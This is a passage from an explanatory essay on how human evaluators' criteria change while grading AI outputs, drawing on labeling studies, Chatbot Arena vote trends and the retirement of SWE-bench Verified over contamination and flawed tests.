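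The lists of criteria limited what the studies could find. A student can't report a criterion that isn't on the list, and a tick next to "accuracy" looks the same whatever the student means by it. Taylor also left topic, the criterion whose meaning seemed to change among the Finnish students, out of the analysis, reasoning that every relevant document must be on topic.

So these studies don't contradict Vakkari and Hakala, but they don't confirm that criteria change much. Taylor and colleagues present their article as statistical confirmation of earlier research, but the results in the dissertation don't support so strong a claim. The earlier research was also divided. Taylor reports that a 1998 study by Bateman followed 35 graduate students and found that the importance of their criteria didn't vary, though it covered only the sources they valued most. Tefko Saracevic, who supervised the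 dissertation, held that searchers keep the same criteria but weight them differently.

### From searchers to overseers

The Finnish students' changing view of general information is the finding most likely to apply to people who judge AI systems. An overseer who is new to a subject may welcome a summary that explains the basics, then find the same explanation tedious after reading fifty such summaries. A rubric whose only criterion is that a summary be "useful" would not record this change, so the overseer's knowledge of the subject would be worth noting with each label.

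The comparison has limits, because a searcher judges what is useful to one person at one moment. A general introduction was useful to the students in the first weeks and less useful once they had read several, so both judgments were correct. An overseer usually judges on behalf of other people, who will not have read the earlier summaries. If the overseer gets bored with introductions and follows that new preference, the summaries could get worse for these readers, whose needs have not changed.

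A searcher who changes their mind can also easily type a new query, and the old judgments stay in a notebook, where they do no harm. But an overseer's old labels remain in the evaluation set or the reward model until someone removes them.

The biggest difference between information search and training a policy is that a library doesn't adapt its documents to the searcher. A new query changes which documents a searcher sees, and the order in which people see documents can influence their judgments, but a paper rejected in January is still on the shelf in May. When developers train a policy on an overseer's labels, the policy stops producing the kinds of output that the overseer rejected. If the overseer later comes to want one of them, there may be none left to reconsider. Studies of searchers can't show how criteria develop when people's judgments change what is produced.

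### Keeping the query fixed on purpose

Some designers still hold the query constant, with good reason. *ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a search over several rounds. A language model writes five short passages that might answer the query, and the system adds them to the query and runs the search. A language model then grades the top ten results from 0 to 3. The next passages borrow vocabulary from the results graded well and avoid vocabulary from those graded poorly. The process runs for at most five rounds.

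By the second round, the system searches with text the user never wrote, but it still grades every result against the user's original query. If it graded against its own expanded query, an off-topic passage would bring in off-topic results, the model would grade them as relevant, and the next passages would be even further off topic. Bigdeli and colleagues say that grading against the original query keeps the feedback tied to what the user needs and stops drift from spreading between rounds. It also saves work, since each document needs only one grade however many times it is retrieved.

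On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, the system raised the average score of a standard keyword search from 0.170 to 0.379, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of the top ten results. The team varied the feedback, the number of rounds, the language models and the search method, but kept the original query as the reference throughout, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from that choice.

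The drift that ADORE prevents comes from the system's own rewriting. No person reads the results between rounds, so no one can learn from them and want something else. A system couldn't score higher on the benchmarks by following such a change, because researchers score every system against the same stored judgments for the original query. Bates's objection to Salton's experiments would apply here too if a user were reading the results between rounds.

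The overseer of the paper summaries could copy this design by grading every batch on accuracy and brevity, the two criteria from the first day. That would have excluded the rule against opening with "This paper", but also the requirement to state uncertainty.

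## How people revise their criteria while grading model outputs

People usually change their criteria while grading if they are free to. Kulesza and colleagues measured this in people labeling web pages in 2014, and Shankar and colleagues described it in people grading a language model's answers in 2024.

### Nine experts and 200 web pages

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk by one of Kulesza's co-authors, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they repeated their first label 81.7% of the time, so each expert changed about 37 of the 200 labels.

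That rate alone is weak evidence of a changed concept, since the annotators in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues contradicted themselves more often, although on harder items. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. For six of the nine experts, significantly more labels changed one way than the other. For an expert who made 37 changes between two categories, significance required at least 25 in the same direction. Random slips would produce such an imbalance for about one expert in twenty, and for six or more out of nine in only about one in a million studies.

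So most of these experts really had shifted, but two sessions aren't enough to tell why. They may have refined their idea of the category during the first session, in which case their earliest labels would be inconsistent with the later ones. They may also have come back a month later slightly stricter or more generous about borderline pages, in which case only their threshold would have changed.

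### Sorting labels into groups

Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled lab study of a tool they called structured labelling. Amershi explains it with pictures of cats. In ordinary labelling, a person puts each item under "cat" or "not cat". A poster of a cat has to go in one of the two, and nothing then marks it as a doubtful case. With structured labelling, the person can create named groups inside each category, such as "cat posters" or "lions". They can move, merge or split the groups at any time, so someone who changes their mind about posters can move all of them at once. An assisted version also recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items to help the person decide.

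People who used the structured tool revised their labels significantly more often than people who used ordinary labelling, and they ended up labelling more consistently. They also preferred the tool. These results fit together, because someone who changes their mind about lions halfway through can go back and relabel the earlier ones to match. But consistent labels aren't necessarily better, since a person who decides on a whim that lions are cats and then moves every lion will also be consistent.

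The groups also preserve part of the reason for a label. If the overseer grading the paper summaries had put some of the accepted ones in a group called "overconfident?", they could easily have found the lenient labels later. But this only works for doubts the overseer already had. Someone who hasn't yet noticed that some summaries hide uncertainty will put them in the main pile with the other accepted ones.

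### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift in nine practitioners who had built products with language models and were trying out EvalGen, the researchers' tool for turning grades into automatic checks. The model under test, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had processed 100 tweets. It was told to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks they were happy with, and they thought aloud as they worked. Some stopped grading after ten outputs, and others continued for up to ten minutes.

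Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns.

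This change made the graders more lenient, unlike the new requirement in the paper-summary example, and brought the standard closer to what the model was already doing. Perhaps the participants realised the strict rule was pointless, since one stray common noun does little harm, or perhaps they had got used to the fault. The looser standard would not help someone who needed a clean list of names.

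The hashtag case looks more like a discovery. One participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag such as #justdoit, while others named the thing behind a hashtag without the symbol, such as "Nike" for #Nike. The instruction not to extract hashtags leaves unclear whether the second kind is allowed. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two other participants disagreed about it. One didn't want Nike extracted at all if it appeared only as a hashtag, and the other wanted Nike included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the "#" character, which matched only the second person's view.

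Another participant twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Grades like these hide a change of criteria from anyone who looks only at the records. They also overstate the grader's reliability and let the first few grades decide later ones.

The researchers didn't count how many grades changed or have participants regrade unchanged outputs, so they can't separate drift from noise numerically. Their evidence is what participants said and did while grading, and some of it is hard to explain as noise. For example, a person who says that "all" should now be "most" is deliberately changing the criterion.

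### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria even after another hour or two of grading. They argue that the criteria depend on the outputs being graded, because participants adapted their criteria to what they saw. New outputs will keep arriving, especially when developers edit the instructions or replace the model, and each change can make the criteria drift further. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep testing what a standard means. They suggest it may be a mistake to assume that a "ground truth" set of labels exists to be collected.

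They also compare it to teachers who update a grading rubric as they discover which errors are common. This comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because a teacher has a finite number of essays and can read them all, fix the rubric and then regrade them.

Whether an overseer is more like the judge or the teacher depends on where the outputs come from. Suppose the model stays the same and makes a certain mistake in a fraction $p$ of its outputs. The chance that a grader has not yet met the mistake after $n$ outputs is

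$$(1-p)^n$$

If a mistake appears in one output out of 20, the chance that a grader hasn't seen it yet is 60% after ten outputs and 0.6% after a hundred. If it appears in one out of 100, the chance is 90% after ten and still 37% after a hundred. Someone who has graded ten outputs should therefore expect to find many new kinds of mistakes, even if their criteria would be almost complete by the end of a day's grading. Both theories predict the drift that Shankar and colleagues saw, and their sessions were too short to tell the two apart. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria.

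The argument is stronger when the system keeps changing, because a new model may make mistakes that the old one never made, and the grader then has to start over. Developers who train a policy on an overseer's labels are deliberately changing its outputs, so their overseer faces the same problem. A grader may also keep reinterpreting criteria after the outputs stop being surprising, for example by rethinking what "most" should mean while looking at the same hundred tweets.

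The choice of participants and task limits the findings too. All nine were experienced developers who had answered a Twitter post about validating automatic checks, so they may have been unusually ready to question their own checks. Eight worked on extracting entities from tweets, and the ninth switched to judging sentiment. None had a product that depended on the results. People who have just received a task from a researcher have to work out what it is for, and some of the apparent drift may reflect that process. An overseer with real users would probably start with firmer ideas, although anyone could fail to anticipate the hashtag question.

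### Before and after seeing outputs

The EvalGen participants looked at the table of outputs before choosing any criteria, so there is no clean record of what they wanted beforehand. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected such a record from a larger group in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's help. Each person read a request, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three answers from different models and could revise or add criteria. Each person did this for three requests, spending about 10 minutes on the first step and 15 on the second. The researchers also gave the task to five language models.

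The experts wrote slightly more criteria in the second step than in the first, and the subjects of the criteria changed. The table gives the average number of criteria per expert. The "after" column counts only criteria that the experts added or revised after seeing the answers.

| Experts | Subject of the criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
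| Dietitians | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Dietitians | Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Dietitians | Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths teachers | Visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |
| Maths teachers | Giving reasons | 5.6 | 4.6 |

None of the ten experts thought of formatting until they saw an answer. The dietitians had already written down their criteria about follow-up questions and had less reason to write them again, so the drop in those criteria doesn't mean that they stopped caring about follow-up questions.

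People added many of the new criteria after seeing a fault in an answer. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which one dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a rule against each. Other criteria were based on something the person liked. After one answer opened with a verdict on whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, another dietitian required answers to give one "right away". The experts, lay people and language models started with quite different criteria but began to write similar ones after seeing the same answers. The language models mostly turned whatever was in the answers into requirements, so they risked making an answer's mistakes part of the standard. Their criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. One model required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

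Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers people saw. They compare such a reaction to *overfitting*, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. An overfitted criterion separates good answers from bad in the batch that prompted it but is useless or misleading elsewhere.

The study contains likely examples of both. The dietitian who ruled out paleo and carb cycling also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she seems to have already held a general view about diets of this kind, and the answer reminded her of two more. It is less clear that the demand for an immediate verdict reflects an existing view. The demand suits a question about one box of cereal, but a dietitian who had seen a good answer with the verdict at the end might never have made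 it.

The design can't show how common each kind is, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request, with no second batch in which a criterion could recur. The study also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without reading any answers, and the researchers had explicitly invited people to refine or add to their lists. Time and encouragement probably account for some of the additions, but they are less likely to explain why the additions resemble the answers so closely.

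Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs if there is money for it. This at least leaves a record of what the experts wanted before a model's outputs influenced them. But nobody has tested this workflow in practice, and the researchers didn't check whether criteria written at either stage produce more reliable scores.

### Editing criteria to satisfy a judge

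Ashktorab and colleagues logged individual edits as fifteen practitioners at one company wrote criteria for an AI judge, ran it on a few outputs, and revised the criteria until they were satisfied. Each practitioner did six tasks, and together they ran the judge 131 times. They averaged fewer than 1.5 runs per task, so they often stopped after the first.

When participants scored outputs one at a time, their most common change was to make a definition more specific, at 37%. For example, someone who had asked for an inclusive office party email added that it should use words like "holiday" and "festive". Others broadened a criterion, added something to exclude, or changed the number of points on the scale. The second most common change, at 18%, was to switch to a different judge model, which doesn't change the criteria.

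Many of the edits to the wording may not reflect a change of mind either. The participants were trying to get the judge's verdicts to match their own, and a person who knows what they want will rewrite a criterion until the judge applies it correctly. One participant added an instruction to review each summary independently of the others, apparently because they suspected the judge wasn't doing so. A count of edits therefore overstates how often people's goals shift.

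After reading the judge's explanation, some participants instead changed the expected verdict they had entered for an output to match the judge's. One said the judge had applied their criterion more accurately than they had and helped them find gaps in a quick assessment. A changed verdict can come from closer scrutiny, as this account suggests, or from giving in to a confident explanation, and the log looks the same in both cases.

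The researchers also found that participants often made criteria too specific, so a set that worked well for summaries of one article would fail on summaries of another. This is the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues worried about, and it happened because each task involved only one article. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend using varied examples. An overseer would also do better to base a criterion on summaries of thirty different papers than on thirty summaries of the same paper.

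Participants ran the judge about 1.8 times per task when scoring single outputs and about 1.1 times when comparing them, a difference of 0.72 runs. People who compared outputs therefore hardly revised their criteria. They may have revised less because a comparison needed only a sentence such as "Which is the best summary?", which left little to edit, and because the judge's explanations were harder to get at in that mode. The difference is therefore weak evidence that comparative criteria are more stable.

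### Working out criteria from comments

Reviewers often leave comments in the margin of a draft without writing down their criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the criteria from such comments. A language model reads a collection of comments and drafts a rubric. For each criterion, it describes when the criterion applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and gives some examples. The model then tests the rubric by using it to predict a reviewer's comment on a passage. Another model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment. Where they differ, the system finds the criteria that led to the prediction, rewrites them and tries again.

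Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version. Most of the benefit came from having a rubric at all, and refinement added a little. The gains were much smaller on the two tasks that used naturally occurring comments, where scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for reviews of research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. For the other seven tasks, the researchers had a model write the drafts and then built the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a fixed set of criteria to find, which real reviewers may not have.

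The system revises its rubric each round as it better estimates the criteria behind a fixed set of comments, so these revisions aren't criteria drift. It treats all the comments as evidence of one set of criteria, much as a standard reward model treats labels. If a reviewer's criteria changed halfway through a pile of drafts, the system might add a condition to the rubric to explain a difference that was really due to when the reviewer commented.

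Dated comments could still be useful for studying drift, because each one ties a reason to a passage and a date. Someone could look up when a reviewer first complained about uncertainty, then find earlier drafts with the same fault. A missing comment is harder to interpret, since the reviewer may have approved of the passage, overlooked the problem or run out of time. Yoshida and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the system only passages that have comments.

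### When several people share the criteria

When the overseer is a team, its members may read the same criterion differently before any of them has changed their mind. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every culture's holidays, and others thought it should mention none. One took "inclusive" to mean a $40 spending limit on gifts. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) trace inconsistent labels from crowdworkers to incomplete or ambiguous guidelines, and note that complete guidelines often take too much effort to write, even for simple concepts. Screening out careless workers doesn't help, because careful people will disagree too.

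Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *MultEval*, watched a team of four teaching experts agree on criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. Each expert first spent ten minutes writing a list alone. The team then had 30 minutes with a tool for proposing changes, testing them on 26 sample answers and voting on them. They spent the first ten minutes pooling their lists and agreeing on a common vocabulary. They disagreed very little after that, and the member acting as administrator accepted proposals without reviewing them. One expert guessed that each person would have produced two or three criteria alone, compared with the seven they wrote together.

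These four people had similar training and got through only a few rounds of revision, so the session is better evidence of how people merge criteria than of how grading changes them. They expected to argue more if a criterion led to results they didn't intend. Members of a team may therefore agree on a first list of criteria and discover their differences only when they see the results of applying it to real outputs.

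The tool is also meant to identify why someone wants a criterion changed. The person might find the wording ambiguous, have different information, expect the judge to work differently, have different goals or simply have different tastes. To test this, two of the researchers separately sorted 40 changes proposed by a language model into these five categories. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.48 for ambiguous wording, 0.41 for different goals and between −0.09 and 0.07 for the other three. They could see the old and new criteria side by side, and in some cases the proposer's reasoning, but they agreed on the reasons for the changes only after discussing them.

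Chiang and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models. One person or group, often the developers, usually had the final say over which criteria to use. One interviewee recalled handing over a list of requirements, from which "they just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". The team's recorded criteria had changed, although nobody had changed their mind about what a good answer was.

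## Rising standards for unchanged models

The people in the grading studies judged a few hundred outputs at most, usually in one sitting. The public site Chatbot Arena has a much longer record. Chen and colleagues used that record in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to find out whether people become harder to satisfy as AI improves.

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes they are right, because a company can change the model behind a product and keep the name. For example, ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March. But someone who had got used to better answers would make the same complaint about an unchanged model.

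### Votes on fixed pairs

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons because it is difficult to hold so many people to one grading rubric. But a vote for "both are bad" is still an absolute judgment that neither answer met the voter's standard.

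Chen and colleagues kept only the votes in which both models were fixed versions. Some were dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0613, which companies publish as unchanging, and others were models whose weights are public. They dropped 23 model names that could point to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. If people reject both answers from one of these pairs more often in June than in January, the cause must be the voters, their prompts, or how the site and the companies run the models and display the answers, rather than a new version of either model.

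Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model in May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Standards may have risen about as fast as the models improved, but we can't tell from the raw share because the mix of models kept changing.

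Suppose voters reject a weak pair 30% of the time in January and 36% in June, and a strong pair 10% and then 16%. If the weak pair gets 80% of the votes in January but only 20% in June, the overall share falls from 26% to 20%, although voters became harsher on both pairs. The researchers avoided this problem with a regression that compares each pair only with itself:

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt} = \alpha_p + \beta\,\text{Months}_t + \mathbf{x}_i'\gamma + \varepsilon_{ipt}$$

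The left side is 1 if vote $i$, on pair $p$ at time $t$, rejects both answers, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own baseline, $\alpha_p$, and $\beta$ is the average change per month. The term $\mathbf{x}_i'\gamma$ optionally adjusts for features of the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{ipt}$ is whatever remains. In the example, $\beta$ would be 1.2 points a month, which adds up to 6 points over five months.

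On Arena, the share of votes rejecting both answers from unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The share averaged 17.1%. In 2024 alone, which accounts for 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. Half of all votes were on model pairs that stayed in use for about two months or less, so the long trend comes from joining many short, overlapping records.

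Fourteen pairs allow a more direct check, because people voted on each at least fifty times in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose about 1.5 points a month. Anything that affected the whole site would have affected every pair, so these aren't fourteen independent confirmations. Among the few pairs in use for six months or more, the share rose by 1.10 points a month, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its speed.

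### Which answer people preferred

The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed flat. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 data, rejections rose by about 14 points, but people who picked an answer still chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time. The estimated change in that share over the period was zero, with a 95% interval of 1.9 points either way. A higher threshold would produce this pattern, since it doesn't affect which of two answers is better. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved towards half.

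The 2023 results are less consistent. In the early months, when few people voted on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. From December on, it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below that level. The evidence for stable preferences therefore comes almost entirely from 2024. Sparse data may explain the earlier fall, but voters may also have changed their minds about what makes an answer better.

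### Other explanations

Chen and colleagues repeated the regression on subsets of the votes, and with extra controls, to test what else could have caused the rise.

| Votes or controls used | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| Controls for the prompt's content | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts without follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
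| Models with public weights | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

Harder prompts could produce the same rise, because an unchanged model gives worse answers to harder questions. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* reports that hard, coding and maths prompts made up a growing share from April 2023 onwards. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) found that prompts also shifted over nearly the same months in WildChat, a separate collection of chatbot conversations.

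The controls for content cover the prompt's language, whether it involves code or maths, and seven other features, such as complexity and domain knowledge. They hardly changed the trend. The trend was slower for easy prompts, as expected if harder prompts caused part of it. But the controls explained only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, even with the prompt's length and any follow-up questions added. A yes-or-no tag for complexity also can't show whether the complex prompts became more complex.

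The researchers therefore estimated how much unrecorded features of the prompts could affect the trend. If these were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones, and a complete set of features could explain 10% of the variation, the trend would fall to 0.98 points a month. It would reach zero only if a complete set could explain 23%, so prompts are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The log contains no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare early and late verdicts on the same question. They instead looked at prompts that the log marks as recurring often. Rejections of answers to these rose by 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error included zero.

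A company can also run a fixed model with new instructions or a different output limit, which would often change the length of its answers. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked gave answers of stable length. It is less certain that the others were unchanged, although different prompts could also have changed the length of their answers. Rejections still rose for the eight stable models, but more slowly.

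Changes to the site are a weaker explanation. The code for the voting page changed 56 times, and rejections rose between the changes. At the eleven biggest changes, the share of rejections moved up or down by 1.6 points on average, the same as at arbitrary dates. In the last week of the data, traffic surged and rejections rose sharply for reasons nobody has established. Without that week, the trend is 1.56.

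The people voting may also have changed. The log records a code based on each voter's network address, and 24,508 of these codes appeared over at least a month. Votes from the same address became harsher, even on the same pair, so new voters can't account for the whole rise. New voters were harsher too. An address's first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair for each month later that the address first appeared.

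Several people may share an address, though, and a regular voter on a new network looks like a newcomer. In the same month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. If regular voters increasingly voted from new addresses, that could explain some of the newcomers' apparent harshness.

### Adaptation-level theory

If newcomers really did arrive with higher standards, they must have acquired them somewhere else. Chen and colleagues draw on *adaptation-level theory*, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed to explain perception. It holds that people judge each thing against an average of what they have already experienced. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, includes a simple version:

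$$J = k\,(S - \bar{S})$$

Here $J$ is the judgment, $S$ is the thing judged, $\bar{S}$ is the average of past experience, and $k$ sets the scale. An answer with a quality of 60 will please someone used to 50 and disappoint someone used to 65. The average cancels out when two answers are compared, just as a threshold does. The theory therefore predicts that as the average rises, people will judge single answers more harshly but their preferences between answers won't change, as happened on Arena in 2024.

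*bayes4psy* describes an experiment in which participants judged the heaviness of film canisters placed in their palms, without seeing them. One group spent ten rounds on canisters of 45 to 85 grams, then moved on to a set of 95 to 135 grams. According to the theory, the second set should feel heavier to this group than to people who had just held even heavier canisters.

For AI, the average would include every assistant a person has used, so someone who has spent months with a newer model elsewhere would be harsh from their first vote on Arena. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* sets out a fuller version of the theory, in which recent experiences count for more. Voters might therefore be especially harsh just after seeing a strong model.

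Chen and colleagues could test this because the site chooses which models each voter sees. They found no such effect. When they compared verdicts from the same voter, a stronger model in the previous round made the next verdict slightly milder, by 0.25 points for each 100 points of the model's rating. Adaptation could still explain the trend, since one more answer may do little to an average built up over months. But the result is also what one would expect if adaptation played no part.

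The researchers had no record of what other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of the models on Arena also rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. They suggest a more decisive experiment in which people are shown stronger or weaker AI and then all rate the same saved answers.

Standards don't always rise. When scientists in a study by Zhang and colleagues rated the same research idea again, typically about three weeks later, their average rating went up by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. The quality of the ideas they had read just before had no clear effect on the rating. Three weeks may be too short for standards to change much, and research ideas may not improve as visibly as chatbots.

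### Subtracting the shared drift

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct for the rise without knowing its cause. To correct the votes on a given model, they used the fixed pairs that did not include it to estimate how far each month's rejection rate was above or below the starting level. They then subtracted that difference from the rejection rate for the model's own pairs. For example, if rejections of a model's pairs rose from 15% to 24% while rejections of the other pairs rose by 8 percentage points, the corrected figure would be 16%.

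They did this for eighteen models with at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Before the correction, seventeen showed a significant rise in rejections, so a company watching one of them would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

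The test estimated the drift on one set of pairs and checked the correction on another, so it is good evidence that nearly all of the drift was common to the models. It isn't evidence that the voters caused the drift, because harder prompts would also have affected every model. The correction also removes the effect of any real increase in what users need, so the researchers recommend publishing the raw and corrected figures together.

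Arena already uses an unchanged model as a reference, but for a different purpose. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site fixes the score of mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1114 and measures the other models relative to it. This makes rankings easier to compare over time, but a model's lead over Mixtral doesn't show how many of the model's answers people would accept.

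More recent figures show why the correction matters. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Peter Gostev of Arena (2026) reports that "both are bad" votes in contests between the top 25 models fell from 17–20% to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and later to about 9%. He also thinks that people's expectations have shifted and that they now ask harder questions. Because the top 25 models changed over this period, the decline could mean that standards stopped rising or that models improved faster than standards rose. Repeated votes on fixed pairs after August 2024 could separate these possibilities.

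### A higher threshold or a new criterion?

Even if the voters caused the whole rise, it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether they raised their threshold or examined the answers more closely. Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known faults to distinguish the two explanations. If voters had become more observant, they would find more of the faults.

The flat share for the stronger model doesn't rule out new criteria. Suppose answer A scores 0.8, answer B scores 0.7, and the threshold is 0.6. The voter then adds a criterion for sources with a weight of 0.3 and scales the old weights down to total 0.7. If neither answer has sources, their scores fall to 0.56 and 0.49. The voter now rejects both but still prefers A, just as if the threshold had risen.

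Voters could also have changed how much weight they gave their existing criteria. That would have helped the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others, and the two effects could cancel in the overall share. Zhang and colleagues could check for this because their scientists scored each idea on eight properties as well as overall. They found that the weights stayed stable. Arena's voters gave no such scores, but LMArena's 2025 release of 140,000 conversations includes the full text alongside the votes, so researchers could at least look for faults that the rejected answers share.

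## What a frozen evaluation set measures after the criteria change

New people vote on Arena every day, so when their standards rise, the scores of unchanged models fall. On a frozen evaluation set, an unchanged model will get about the same score next year as it does today, even if the overseer wants something else by then.

### Three ways a set goes stale

Suppose the overseer of the paper summaries builds an automatic checker that accepts or rejects summaries, and tests it against the 100 stored verdicts, six of which the overseer would now reverse. A checker that agrees with today's overseer about every summary will score 94%, and it can only score higher by accepting summaries that the overseer now rejects. In general, when a set contains *reversed labels*, raising the score beyond a certain point moves the checker away from the current goal.

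A set can also leave out a criterion. If the overseer scores new models with the rule from the first day, which covers only accuracy and brevity, a model can hide uncertainty in every summary without losing a point. The overseer can fix this by adding a check for hidden uncertainty, as long as some of the papers report tentative results. If every paper reports a settled result, the summaries have no uncertainty to hide, and the overseer needs different papers.

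The pass mark can also go out of date. An overseer who used to accept summaries scoring 0.6 may now want 0.8. Anyone who kept the scores can quickly recount the passes, but someone who kept only the verdicts has to rescore every accepted summary. The rejected summaries don't need rescoring, because any that failed the lower mark will also fail the higher one.

Evaluation sets also wear out for reasons unrelated to the overseer's goal, and these need different repairs.

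| Problem | Cause | Has the overseer's goal changed? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed label | The overseer would now give the opposite verdict | Yes | Relabel |
| Untested criterion | The tasks or scoring rule miss something the overseer wants | Sometimes | Add checks or tasks |
| Outdated pass mark | The overseer has become harder or easier to satisfy | Yes | Recount or regrade |
| Contamination | Models saw the tasks or answers in training | No | Write new, private tasks |
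| Saturation | The best models pass almost everything | No | Write harder tasks |
| Wrong answer key | The scoring rule never matched the goal | No | Correct the rule |

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, had all three of the problems that don't involve a changed goal. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives the code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix, which passes if it satisfies a set of tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and urged other developers to do the same.

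OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

The other reason is that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests checked for three bugs, but the description covered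 only one.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. Yet on 1 September 2026 the top model on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard scored 97%. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have been trained on the answers or become good at guessing unstated requirements. The top three models were within 0.8 points of one another, a difference of four tasks, so the set could no longer separate them.

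Nobody had changed their mind about what a good fix was, and the rule about `get_annotation` was as wrong in 2024 as in 2026. The six lenient labels on the paper summaries are comparable to that rule only if the overseer discovered the criterion about uncertainty, rather than creating it while grading.

A newer set can have the same faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

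### Criteria that nobody tested

Even a correct test covers only some of what people want from a patch. The maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts also want code that is easy to read and follows the project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

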